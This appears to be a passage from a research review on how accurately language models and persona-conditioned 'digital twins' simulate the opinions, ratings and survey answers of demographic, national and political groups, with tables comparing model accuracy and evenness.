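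The main objection is that base models were easier to improve. Their unconditioned scores were 0.077 lower, and they spread their predictions almost evenly across the five ratings, so any information that sharpened a prediction might have helped. To check this, the researchers counted only whether the model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. The average gain for base models increased to 3.2 percentage points, so profiles improved their choice of rating. The average gain for instruction-tuned models remained near zero. The direction of the effect stayed the same for 14 of the 16 groups, but the gain for people with college degrees disappeared.

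There is therefore fairly good evidence that something after pretraining makes profiles less reliable. This fits SimBench, where instruction tuning lowered scores on questions that divided people. The comparison does not show which part of the later training is responsible, because it treats example answers, preference tuning and safety training as one step. The researchers also gave both kinds of model the same prompt text but used a chat format only for the instruction-tuned ones, which could account for some of the difference. Testing versions of a model saved after each stage of training would separate these explanations.

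Using a larger model does not seem to make profiles more useful. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones matched people's ratings much better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between the score and the logarithm of the model's size. But across all 23 models, size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

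### How the wording of the persona prompt changes the results

Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt written as an interview, in which the person is asked about their background and answers "I am White", instead of the model being told "you are White". For instruction-tuned models, this lowered the average effect of a profile by 0.020 and made it negative for all 16 groups, including White people and men. For base models, the effect stayed positive for every group.

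The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models therefore holds when the prompt is reworded, but the finding that profiles improve predictions for White people and men does not. With the interview prompt, an instruction-tuned judge predicted every group better without a profile.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reached a more favourable conclusion about interviews. They combined three ways of assigning a role (direct instruction, third-person description and interview) with three ways of indicating identity (a surname and title, a plain description such as "a Hispanic woman", and labelled categories). They tested five instruction-tuned models on American survey questions and on writing self-descriptions. Interviews brought the simulated survey answers closer to real ones, and interviews and names each made the self-descriptions less stereotyped.

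The two studies may be compatible. Lutz and colleagues compared the accuracy of different persona prompts, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared each prompt with a version that had no profile. An interview could make predictions more accurate overall while reducing the benefit of adding the profile. The tasks also differ, and nobody appears to have run both comparisons on the same texts and models.

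The wording of a persona prompt can affect one group far more than others. When Lutz and colleagues asked OLMo-2-32B in English to think of a Hispanic person and describe them, almost 99% of the self-descriptions were not in English. All were in English when the prompt gave the same identity in an interview. The model almost never had this problem with other racial groups. A researcher who tested only one of these wordings would either conclude that the model was especially poor at simulating Hispanic people or miss the problem.

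Related work on chatbot replies suggests that wording can also determine whether a study finds group differences. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models information about a user's age, gender or race in six ways, then asked for advice or writing help. They looked for differences in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in one combination when a name appeared in the model's background instructions, in nine when the model saw real conversation histories, and in 20 when the user stated the attribute directly. The conversation histories are closest to what a deployed chatbot would see. These figures describe the chatbots' own replies, but testing a judge with only one kind of profile could be similarly misleading.

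The ranking of racial groups also depends on what the judge predicts. In the survey test by Lutz and colleagues, simulated answers were closest to those of Black Americans and furthest from those of White Americans, the reverse of the usual order for text ratings. For their best model, the average distance was about 0.12 for Black Americans and 0.15 to 0.16 for White Americans, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

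## Nationality and language in simulated survey answers from 59 countries

People's answers to questions about values differ more by country than by age, gender, education or income. A model that misjudges nationality can therefore make larger errors than one that misjudges age. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how evenly nine open-weight models simulate the people of 59 countries.

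The study measured how accurately models simulated groups' survey answers, not their choices between chatbot replies. It tested versions of Llama, Mistral, GLM and Qwen from 2023 and 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about how accurate the best current models are.

### How the study scored each country

The human answers came from the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey. Jian and colleagues kept 160 questions asked in all 59 countries. They divided each country's respondents into subgroups by pairs of attributes from gender, age, education and income. One subgroup was Ethiopians aged 18 to 24 on the eighth of ten income steps. After they dropped subgroups with ten or fewer people and those without counterparts in other countries, 2,420 remained, between 34 and 47 per country.

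The researchers described a subgroup to the model in the second person ("You are from Ethiopia") and asked for one answer letter. They used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters as the predicted distribution of answers. In a check on four models, this gave almost the same predictions as sampling 100 answers to each prompt.

They defined accuracy as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the real and predicted answers. JSD compares each of the two distributions with their average. If *pᵢ* is the real share of people choosing option *i*, *qᵢ* is the predicted share and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, then

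JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*).

JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If 90% of people choose the first of two options and the model predicts an even split, JSD is 0.15 and accuracy is 0.85. Like total variation distance, JSD ignores the order of the options.

The published scores may be square roots of this quantity, which some software returns under a similar name. Jian and colleagues report that otherwise similar men and women differed by 0.214 on average. Under the formula above, that is larger than the difference between a 75–25 split and a 25–75 split, which seems too large. The comparisons between countries are therefore easier to trust than the absolute scores.

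To measure inequality, the researchers averaged the scores within each country and calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the country scores divided by their mean. A lower CV means more even accuracy. Suppose two models simulate three countries:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
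| Model 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.026 |

Model 2's accuracy varies much less across countries, but Model 1 is more accurate in every country. A low coefficient of variation therefore does not by itself show that a model predicts answers accurately for its worst-predicted country.

### Why the most accurate model was not the most even

Mean accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739, and the CV from 0.0286 to 0.0546. The table's last column gives the approximate score of each model's worst-predicted country, calculated from the published gap and ratio between the highest and lowest scores.

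| Model | Mean accuracy | CV | Lowest country score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.66 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.0286 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.0430 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.0451 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.0363 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.0450 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.0546 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.0446 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.0526 | 0.48 |

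GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model but only the seventh most even. Its highest country score was about 0.09 above that of ChatGLM3-6B, the most even model, and its lowest was about 0.05 above. Jian and colleagues also combined accuracy and evenness into one score, on which ChatGLM3-6B ranks first. GLM-4-9B is still the better choice for someone who cares mainly about the worst-predicted country, since its lowest country score is higher than the average score of seven of the other models.

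Larger models were not more even. Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate than the two smaller Qwen models but had the highest CV of all nine models, and Llama-3-70B was no better than Llama-3-8B on either measure. But the ranking of models by evenness changed considerably when the researchers weighted questions equally instead of topics (rank correlation 0.57), while the ranking of countries barely changed (0.94).

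### Which countries the models simulated best and worst

The models were most accurate for Australia, North America and Europe, and less accurate for Middle Eastern countries including Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with income per person, internet use and a national index of innovation. It also rose with the quality of government, which the World Bank rates on measures such as the rule of law and control of corruption.

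Most models were also more accurate for countries that score high on individualism and indulgence (a relaxed attitude to enjoying life), and less accurate for countries where people more readily accept unequal power.

These correlations don't show that wealth or internet access makes a population easier to simulate. Rich countries also tend to have more internet users, stronger institutions and more individualistic cultures, and a comparison of 59 countries can't separate these explanations. Neighbouring countries also resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated countries would. The main test used English prompts, although many respondents had answered in other languages.

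Sample size is another possible explanation. The survey interviewed 2,596 people in the United States and 4,018 in Canada, but about 1,200 each in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Smaller samples lower measured accuracy, as they did for Black and Asian raters in the studies of offensive text. The effect is probably modest, because doubling a subgroup from 20 people to 40 would raise a perfect model's score by about 0.01 on a question with four options. The models' scores differed by 0.10 to 0.14 between their highest and lowest countries.

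Jian and colleagues tested whether countries with larger differences between their subgroups were harder to simulate. They found no consistent relationship, with a median correlation of 0.13 across the nine models.

More than 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but GLM-4-9B predicted roughly 40% for both. On more than half of all questions, its predictions for Iraqis were closer to Americans' real answers than to Iraqis' own.

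Jian and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards the country better represented in the training data. The family question only weakly supports this interpretation, because the model was also wrong about Americans. A model that ignored nationality and spread its predictions across the options would make the same error.

A repeat of the test used International Social Survey Programme questions about the environment, health, gender and national identity. GLM-4-9B was again the most accurate model, at 0.737. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy again varied most between countries, with a CV of 0.0525, while Mistral-7B's varied least, at 0.0308. The results confirm that accuracy varies between countries, but they are much weaker evidence about poorer countries because the test covers only 20 countries, more than half of them European and none in Latin America.

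### Prompting in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish

The survey has official translations, so Jian and colleagues could ask the questions in the respondents' own language. They tested eight models on 27 countries where Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English is a main language. Accuracy usually rose when the prompt was in the local language, but it fell for the Llama-3 models in Arabic-speaking countries and for Qwen2.5-3B in Spanish-speaking ones.

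The largest change they describe concerns Jordan. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security over freedom, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on freedom when prompted in English to answer as a Jordanian, but put 79.2% on security when prompted in Arabic. By the formula above, its accuracy on this question rose from 0.24 to 0.98.

For four models (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B), the gains were fairly even across language groups, so inequality fell or stayed about the same. For the other four, the gains were concentrated in particular languages, and accuracy became less even. The CV for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.1035, nearly twice the highest value in the main test, although the two tests cover different countries. Jian and colleagues describe this as moving the inequality, because another language group replaced English speakers as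 the best predicted.

Prompting in the local language seems to help mainly when the prompt also names the country. Wedgwood and colleagues translated English prompts that named no country and measured how far the models' answers were from people's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the English prompts, the change ranged from a decrease of 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to an increase of 0.034 for Qwen3-235B. Language can also affect whether a model answers at all. When asked to predict how someone from a named country would respond, Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of questions, largely because it often refused in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, in Russian and Hindi.

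*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared models with individual American and Chinese participants, also found that language and persona interact. Its results suggest that, on World Values Survey questions, models adopt a national persona more readily when the prompt is in the matching language. A model's country of origin had no consistent effect. On a questionnaire about morality, national personas worked better for participants from the model's own country, but on the World Values Survey they worked better for participants from the other country.

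### Adding a group's answers to other questions

The most effective change was to give the model more information. For each question, Jian and colleagues added the subgroup's real answers to three other questions from the survey. A prompt might state, for example, that the person was 100% likely to call religion very important in their life. The researchers chose the three questions in four ways:

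- by the words they shared with the target question;
- by similarity of meaning, as measured by the model's internal representations;
- by similarity to a version of the question that the model had first elaborated in its own words;
- by how often academic papers mentioned the same concepts together.

Accuracy rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of nine models and four methods, and became more even in 35. The exceptions show how differently the two measures can behave. The table again includes approximate scores for the worst- and best-predicted countries.

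| Model and prompt | Mean accuracy | CV | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, profile only | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| GLM-4-9B, shared words | 0.768 | 0.0255 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B, profile only | 0.642 | 0.0430 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B, shared words | 0.607 | 0.0252 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, profile only | 0.539 | 0.0446 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, elaborated question | 0.573 | 0.0716 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

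With the extra information, GLM-4-9B's scores became more even across countries because the lowest score rose while the highest barely changed. Llama-2-7B's scores also became more even, but only because the score for its best-predicted country fell. Qwen2.5-7B's average score improved, but almost all of the improvement was in countries it already simulated fairly well.

Jian and colleagues suggest that when a model elaborates a question, it adds its own assumptions and then retrieves answers that fit them. When Qwen2.5-7B predicted how far Mexicans trust people of other nationalities, its default prediction was concentrated on "trust somewhat". Choosing questions by shared words moved the prediction closer to the real answers, while elaborating the question moved it back towards the default.

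On the second survey, choosing questions by shared words raised the nine models' average accuracy from 0.598 to 0.648 and lowered their average CV from about 0.040 to 0.024, so the benefit is not specific to one questionnaire.

The method needs real answers from the very group the model is supposed to simulate, which limits its practical use. Some of the gain may also come from chance features of small subgroups. If 16 people happen to be unusually religious for their country, their answers to one question will help predict their answers to another, but not necessarily the answers of other people with the same profile.

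### Further training on a language's text

If a model simulates a population badly because it has seen too little text in that population's language, training it on more such text should help. To test this, Jian and colleagues used existing versions of Llama-2-7B that had been trained further on English mixed with Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. They gave these models and the original the same instruction tuning, so that only the language training differed.

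Average accuracy rose slightly for all six language groups. The average gain for Arabic was about 1.6% of the original score, with Morocco gaining 3.4%, Egypt gaining 0.9% and Jordan losing 1.2%. Accuracy also fell on some questions in groups that gained overall. Arabic text comes from many societies, so adding more of it may help a model with only some Arabic-speaking countries.

Models built for a particular language did not do better either. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three of them with GPT-5.4, measuring how much closer a model came to a country's real answers when asked to predict how someone from there would respond:

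| Language and countries | Specialised model | Its improvement | GPT-5.4's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (Egypt, Jordan, Morocco) | Jais-2-8B | −0.022 | 0.114 |
| Hindi (India) | Airavata | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Russian (Russia) | YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 0.010 | 0.081 |

The specialised models are probably much smaller than GPT-5.4, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of language training. It does show that a local model isn't always better at simulating local people.

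### Preference tuning with human and AI labels

Jian and colleagues also gave five models extra preference tuning on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, using either the original human labels or labels from a GPT model. They tried both direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that a reward model scores above the group's average.

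The main test included three of the five models as they were before this extra tuning. The table gives their accuracy, with the CV in brackets.

| Model | Before | DPO, human labels | DPO, AI labels | GRPO, human labels | GRPO, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 (0.0363) | 0.579 (0.0411) | 0.558 (0.0372) | 0.533 (0.0523) | 0.533 (0.0422) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 (0.0526) | 0.512 (0.0682) | 0.502 (0.0686) | 0.511 (0.0502) | 0.502 (0.0533) |
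| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 (0.0446) | 0.514 (0.0636) | 0.511 (0.0646) | 0.529 (0.0478) | 0.520 (0.0437) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases and became less even in ten. The two Llama models started from different versions than those in the main test, so their results can't be compared in the same way. Jian and colleagues conclude that preference tuning did not systematically improve accuracy or evenness across the five models on either survey.

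Human labels were slightly less harmful than AI labels. Across the five models and two methods, they gave higher accuracy in eight of ten comparisons and tied in one, but the average difference was only about 0.005. They also gave more even results in seven of the ten.

This fits the SimBench finding that instruction tuning hurts predictions on questions that divide people. But all five models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more general-purpose preference data. It does not show the effect of the first round of preference tuning, or of tuning on preferences collected from the countries that the models simulate badly.

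### Other predictions by country

Studies of other survey questions also found larger errors in poorer and less connected countries. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their profiles. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a statistical regression. Their errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use.

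The models also understated national differences. After adjusting for income, health and other personal circumstances, actual life satisfaction in different countries ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and the low satisfaction of Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans.

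Part of this gap may reflect differences in satisfaction rather than nationality. All the models did worst with people who reported low satisfaction, wherever they lived, so a country with many such people will look hard to predict. The hardest country also varied by model. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 made their largest errors on Ethiopia, but Gemma 3 made its largest on Mexico and its smallest on Iraq.

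Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, found a similar pattern in 125 countries. Four models predicted people's guesses about what share of their compatriots would give money to fight climate change. Errors were smaller in countries with higher incomes and more internet use, but income accounted for only 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%.

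Newer models still tend to match Americans best. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, answered questions about values with and without an instruction to respond as someone from one of six countries. The United States was the closest match in both cases.

Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming the country helped most for Jordan, Egypt, India and China and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. This seems to be the opposite result, but they measured improvement over the model's answer to an English prompt that named no country. If a model's default answers are already fairly close to American ones, telling it that the person is American leaves less room for improvement. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.025 for the United States and by an average of 0.114 for the three Arabic-speaking countries.

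The same study found that wording matters when a prompt names a country. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.031 when told to answer as if it were from the country and by 0.073 when asked how someone from there would answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 0.019 with either wording. Jian and colleagues used prompts that assign a role, but asking for a prediction may work better for some models.

### Judging replies and stories by country

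Tests that more closely resemble chatbot preferences rank countries less consistently. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), five models had to choose the reply that best suited the communication style of each of eight countries. Average accuracy was highest for the United States and the Netherlands (both 64%), followed by Nigeria (59%), and lowest for India (49%). The percentages imply only 48 conversations per country, so the order in the middle is uncertain. The correct answers also reflected what people in a culture generally accept, which may differ from what an individual user prefers.

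*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested two general reward models on the real choices of PRISM participants from seven countries. The models received no description of the user.

| Country | OpenAssistant reward model | Tülu 3 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 63.6% |
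| Israel | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 63.4% |

Mexico was lowest for both, barely above chance. National income doesn't explain the rest of the order well, since the OpenAssistant model did better on South Africans than on Canadians or Australians. The Mexican result seems to be based on about 366 comparisons from a small number of people, so its margin of error is more than five points.

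Training on each country's own preferences had mixed results. It raised accuracy for Mexicans to 60.9% with the OpenAssistant model but only to 52.2% with the Tülu model.

National averages can also hide large differences within a country. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared model judges' scores for AI-generated stories with those of raters from five African communities. GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.88 with Luo raters' scores but only 0.51 with Kikuyu raters' scores, although both peoples live mainly in Kenya. Its correlation with amaXhosa raters, from South Africa, was 0.28, and none of the five judges had a statistically significant correlation with them. South Africans were among the better-predicted groups in the PRISM test, but those participants were fluent English speakers on a research website.

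Dialect can matter as much as nationality. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones on customer-service tasks. They measured how often an AI agent completed the task, not whether the user liked its replies. For each group, they averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across six levels of difficulty.

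| Real users aged 18 to 34 | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| American, Standard American English | 13.0 |
| Kenyan | 15.6 |
| Nigerian | 17.6 |
| Indian | 18.9 |
| American, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 |

Simulated users matched young Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English as poorly as they matched young Indians. Each group had only about 40 people, who completed four tasks each, so chance alone would produce a gap of several points. The difference between the American groups is better supported because it also appeared across all ages, at 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

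No study appears to have reported how accurately persona-conditioned judges predict which chatbot replies speakers of different languages choose. Suitable data have been rare, and *PLURAL* (2026) describes PRISM's samples from individual countries as too small for training country-specific models. The Community Alignment dataset now makes such a test possible, since 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English and half of its participants completed at least 26 conversations. But Zhang and colleagues collected none of it in the Middle East, where Jian and colleagues found some of the lowest accuracy.

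## Age, religion and politics among American survey respondents and their digital twins

Long American opinion surveys record each respondent's age, religion, politics and income, so researchers can use them to make comparisons within one country. The first large study of this kind compared models with whole groups. Later studies built digital twins of individual respondents and compared each twin with the person it represented. All of these studies measured survey answers or choices in experiments, not preferences between chatbot replies.

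### OpinionQA's 60 American groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, the dataset from which Dong and colleagues later drew their survey task. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. They measured how closely each model's distribution of answers matched each group's using the earth mover's distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

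The prompts in the main test did not describe a person, so the scores measure how closely a model's default answers resembled each group's opinions, not how well the model could imitate that group. All 60 groups were closer to the general population than any model was. Most models' answers differed from the population's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ.

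The table compares two of OpenAI's models.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model came closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while the instruction-tuned model came closest to liberals and people with high incomes. The gap between liberals and very conservative people in the last column is 0.060, which is equivalent to moving 18% of the answers to an adjacent option on a four-option question.

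Religion showed a similar shift. Base models came closest to Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models came closer to people with no religion, and to religious people other than Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus. People aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services scored low with every model. Some of these groups overlap, such as widowed and older people, so their low scores may not be separate problems. Santurkar and colleagues link older people's low scores to how few older people were among the raters who supplied preferences.

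The scores also fell because text-davinci-003 gave almost no weight to minority opinions. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and it chose answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. The model would have scored as a good match for Democrats on a test that checked only the most common answer, even though its answers left out the views of the many Democrats who disagree with their party.

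Naming the group in the prompt helped only a little, even when the prompt was chosen using the group's real answers. Santurkar and colleagues tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions with three prompts: a survey answer that stated the group, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever prompt came closest to the group's real answers, which is possible only if those answers are already known. Most models improved by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

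### How a mega-study tested digital twins

A digital twin has far more to work from than OpenAI's early models, which had only a group label. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used twins from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who answered over 500 questions in four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. The questions covered 14 demographic facts, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences, purchases and classic experiments on biased judgment. To make a twin, the researchers put one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the prompt and told the model to answer new questions as that person would.

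They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, political donations, privacy and news sharing. Altogether 1,784 people took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions. The main model was GPT-4.1.

Peng and colleagues measured individual-level accuracy by distance, not by exact matches:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

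If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who did too.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
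| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full survey record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from the full record correlated better with people's answers than twins built from demographics alone, but they were not significantly more accurate. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, but both kinds of twins are off by one point on every answer.

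Full twins also answered more like demographic twins than like the real people. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic twin's and 0.252 from the real person's. In one study, nearly all the twins gave high school as their father's highest level of education.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins from the same dataset with models including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Across 17 tasks, accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30.

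Part of the difficulty is that the 500 earlier answers in a profile evidently contain only limited information about how someone will respond in a new kind of study. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the full survey records and up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its average correlation was still below 0.29.

### Which people's twins were least accurate

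Peng and colleagues calculated the average accuracy of each person's twin and trained a statistical model to predict it from the 14 demographic facts. The model estimated the effect of each fact with the others held constant. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, and for those who attended religious services moderately often.

The results for politics and religious attendance may partly reflect how accuracy was measured. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a twin's answer will usually be further from a person's when that person chooses the ends of the scale. If strong partisans and very devout people choose the ends more often, their accuracy will be lower even if the twins represent their views as well as other people's. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

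They plotted the group differences without stating their sizes. Park and colleagues did measure gaps for the same four attributes in their simulations of General Social Survey answers, which they scored by exact matches. When Claude Opus 5.5 received only demographics, its accuracy for the best- and worst-predicted groups differed by 7.9 percentage points for political ideology, 6.9 for education, 3.7 for income and 2.7 for religious attendance. Chance probably inflates these gaps somewhat, because the groups compared were picked for having the highest and lowest accuracy.

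Gender made almost no difference in that study, with a gap of at most 0.8 points whatever the profile contained. Race made a small difference, with a gap of 1.8 points when the profile contained only demographics.

The evidence on age is mixed. The models in OpinionQA matched people aged 65 or over poorly, but in a study of job preferences by Peng and colleagues, digital twins matched this group slightly better than people aged 30 to 49. The twins' average answer did not differ significantly from the human average on three of eight workplace preferences for the older group and on only one for the younger group. The researchers describe the differences by age, race and gender as quite limited. The test is also weak, because it compared averages and because smaller groups are less likely to show a significant difference.

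The evidence that religion is a source of error is more consistent, although the studies measure religion differently. In OpinionQA, the models poorly matched the views of people who often attend religious services. The digital twins' accuracy also varied with attendance, and SimBench scores fell most for groups defined by religious practice. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of 11 models as simulated survey respondents, found that some of the least faithful accounts of people's views came from records that disclosed their religion or ethnic origin. Six of the models portrayed people of Mexican origin as less likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, when real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely to consider it important.

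A demographic profile can also be too coarse to capture religious differences. The form in *Twin-2K-500* has a single category for both evangelical Protestants and members of more liberal Protestant churches. Its question about religious attendance only partly separates the two groups.

### Knowledge, fairness and regulation in a study of fees

One of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues shows how such errors arise for particular people. The researchers asked 400 people and their twins about 19 fees that businesses add to their prices, such as hotel resort and credit-card balance transfer fees. Each person saw six.

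People picked the correct definition of a fee 51.8% of the time, while their twins did so 99.9% of the time, so the twins failed to predict nearly all of the mistakes people made. For someone who understood only two of the six fees, the twin would get four answers wrong, while for someone who understood all six, it would get none wrong. If less educated people knew less about the fees, this alone would make their twins less accurate.

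The prompt had told the model to allow for human limitations, uncertainty and biases, and each profile included 85 questions on reasoning ability, but this was not enough to make the twins answer wrongly when their humans did. Zhang and Ma found the same problem in other models. Three of the models they tested gave the correct figure of 54 in at least 92% of cases when asked to estimate the number of African countries. In another question, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins from five models refused a risky vaccine, compared with roughly 45% of people in typical studies.

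The twins did better on fairness, at least on average. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the fees an average rating of 3.28 and the twins gave them 3.27. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in this average. The twins rated ticket delivery fees higher than people did (3.61 versus 2.56) and car-rental toll devices lower (3.27 versus 4.15).

The twins' ratings also varied half as much as people's, with a standard deviation of 0.62 compared with 1.24. Suppose a man considers most fees outrageous and rates them 1.5 on average. Even if the twins ranked everyone perfectly, his twin's rating would be about 2.4. The ranking is far from perfect, so his twin's rating will probably be closer to 3.3. Spreading out the twins' ratings would make the group look more realistic, but it would not necessarily bring his twin's rating closer to his own.

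On regulation, by contrast, the twins exaggerated the differences between people. Participants said how strongly they supported government regulation of pricing, again from 1 to 7. For each step towards the conservative end of a five-step political scale, people's support fell by 0.44 points and the twins' support fell by 0.97. The twins also supported regulation more overall. If *c* is how many steps more conservative a person is than the average participant, the twins' average error was

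twin − person = 0.44 − 0.53*c*.

The next table applies these figures to four invented people who are two steps from the average. It shows answers relative to the average human answer, and the twins' answers come from the fitted line.

| Person | Her answer | Her twin's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative with typical views | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0.6 too low |
| Conservative who favours regulation | +1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 too low |
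| Liberal with typical views | +0.9 | +2.4 | 1.5 too high |
| Liberal who opposes regulation | −1.0 | +2.4 | 3.4 too high |

Prediction errors are largest for people who disagree with their own side. Errors are also larger here for typical liberals than for typical conservatives, because the twins' general support for regulation adds to the exaggeration on the left and offsets part of it on the right. Actual twins would vary around the line, because their profiles also contain hundreds of other answers.

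A study of news sharing found a similar exaggeration. When choosing what to share, twins gave far more weight to an article's political slant than their human counterparts did. But the twins were not more partisan in every respect. In another study, people disapproved of donors who gave to both parties, while the twins disapproved less and sometimes approved.

### A model's political lean and its accuracy about partisans

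A model has a political lean if its answers are shifted towards one side on average. A model without a lean can still be inaccurate about partisans. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 60% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans support a policy. A model that predicts 80% and 20% has no lean, because its overall average is correct, but it is off by 20 points for each party. A model that predicts 70% and 50% leans towards the policy but gets the difference between the parties right.

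In the fees study, the twins both leaned towards regulation (the constant of 0.44 in the formula) and exaggerated the effect of ideology (the 0.53). These errors cancel for people just under one step more conservative than average, so their twins are right on average. Removing the lean would make the twins of liberals more accurate but increase the average error for very conservative people.

Park and colleagues tested for the two problems separately with Claude Opus 5.5. On 92 survey questions related to ideology, simulations given only demographics leaned liberal by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. But they greatly exaggerated how well ideology predicts opinion. The average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among people and 0.57 in the simulations.

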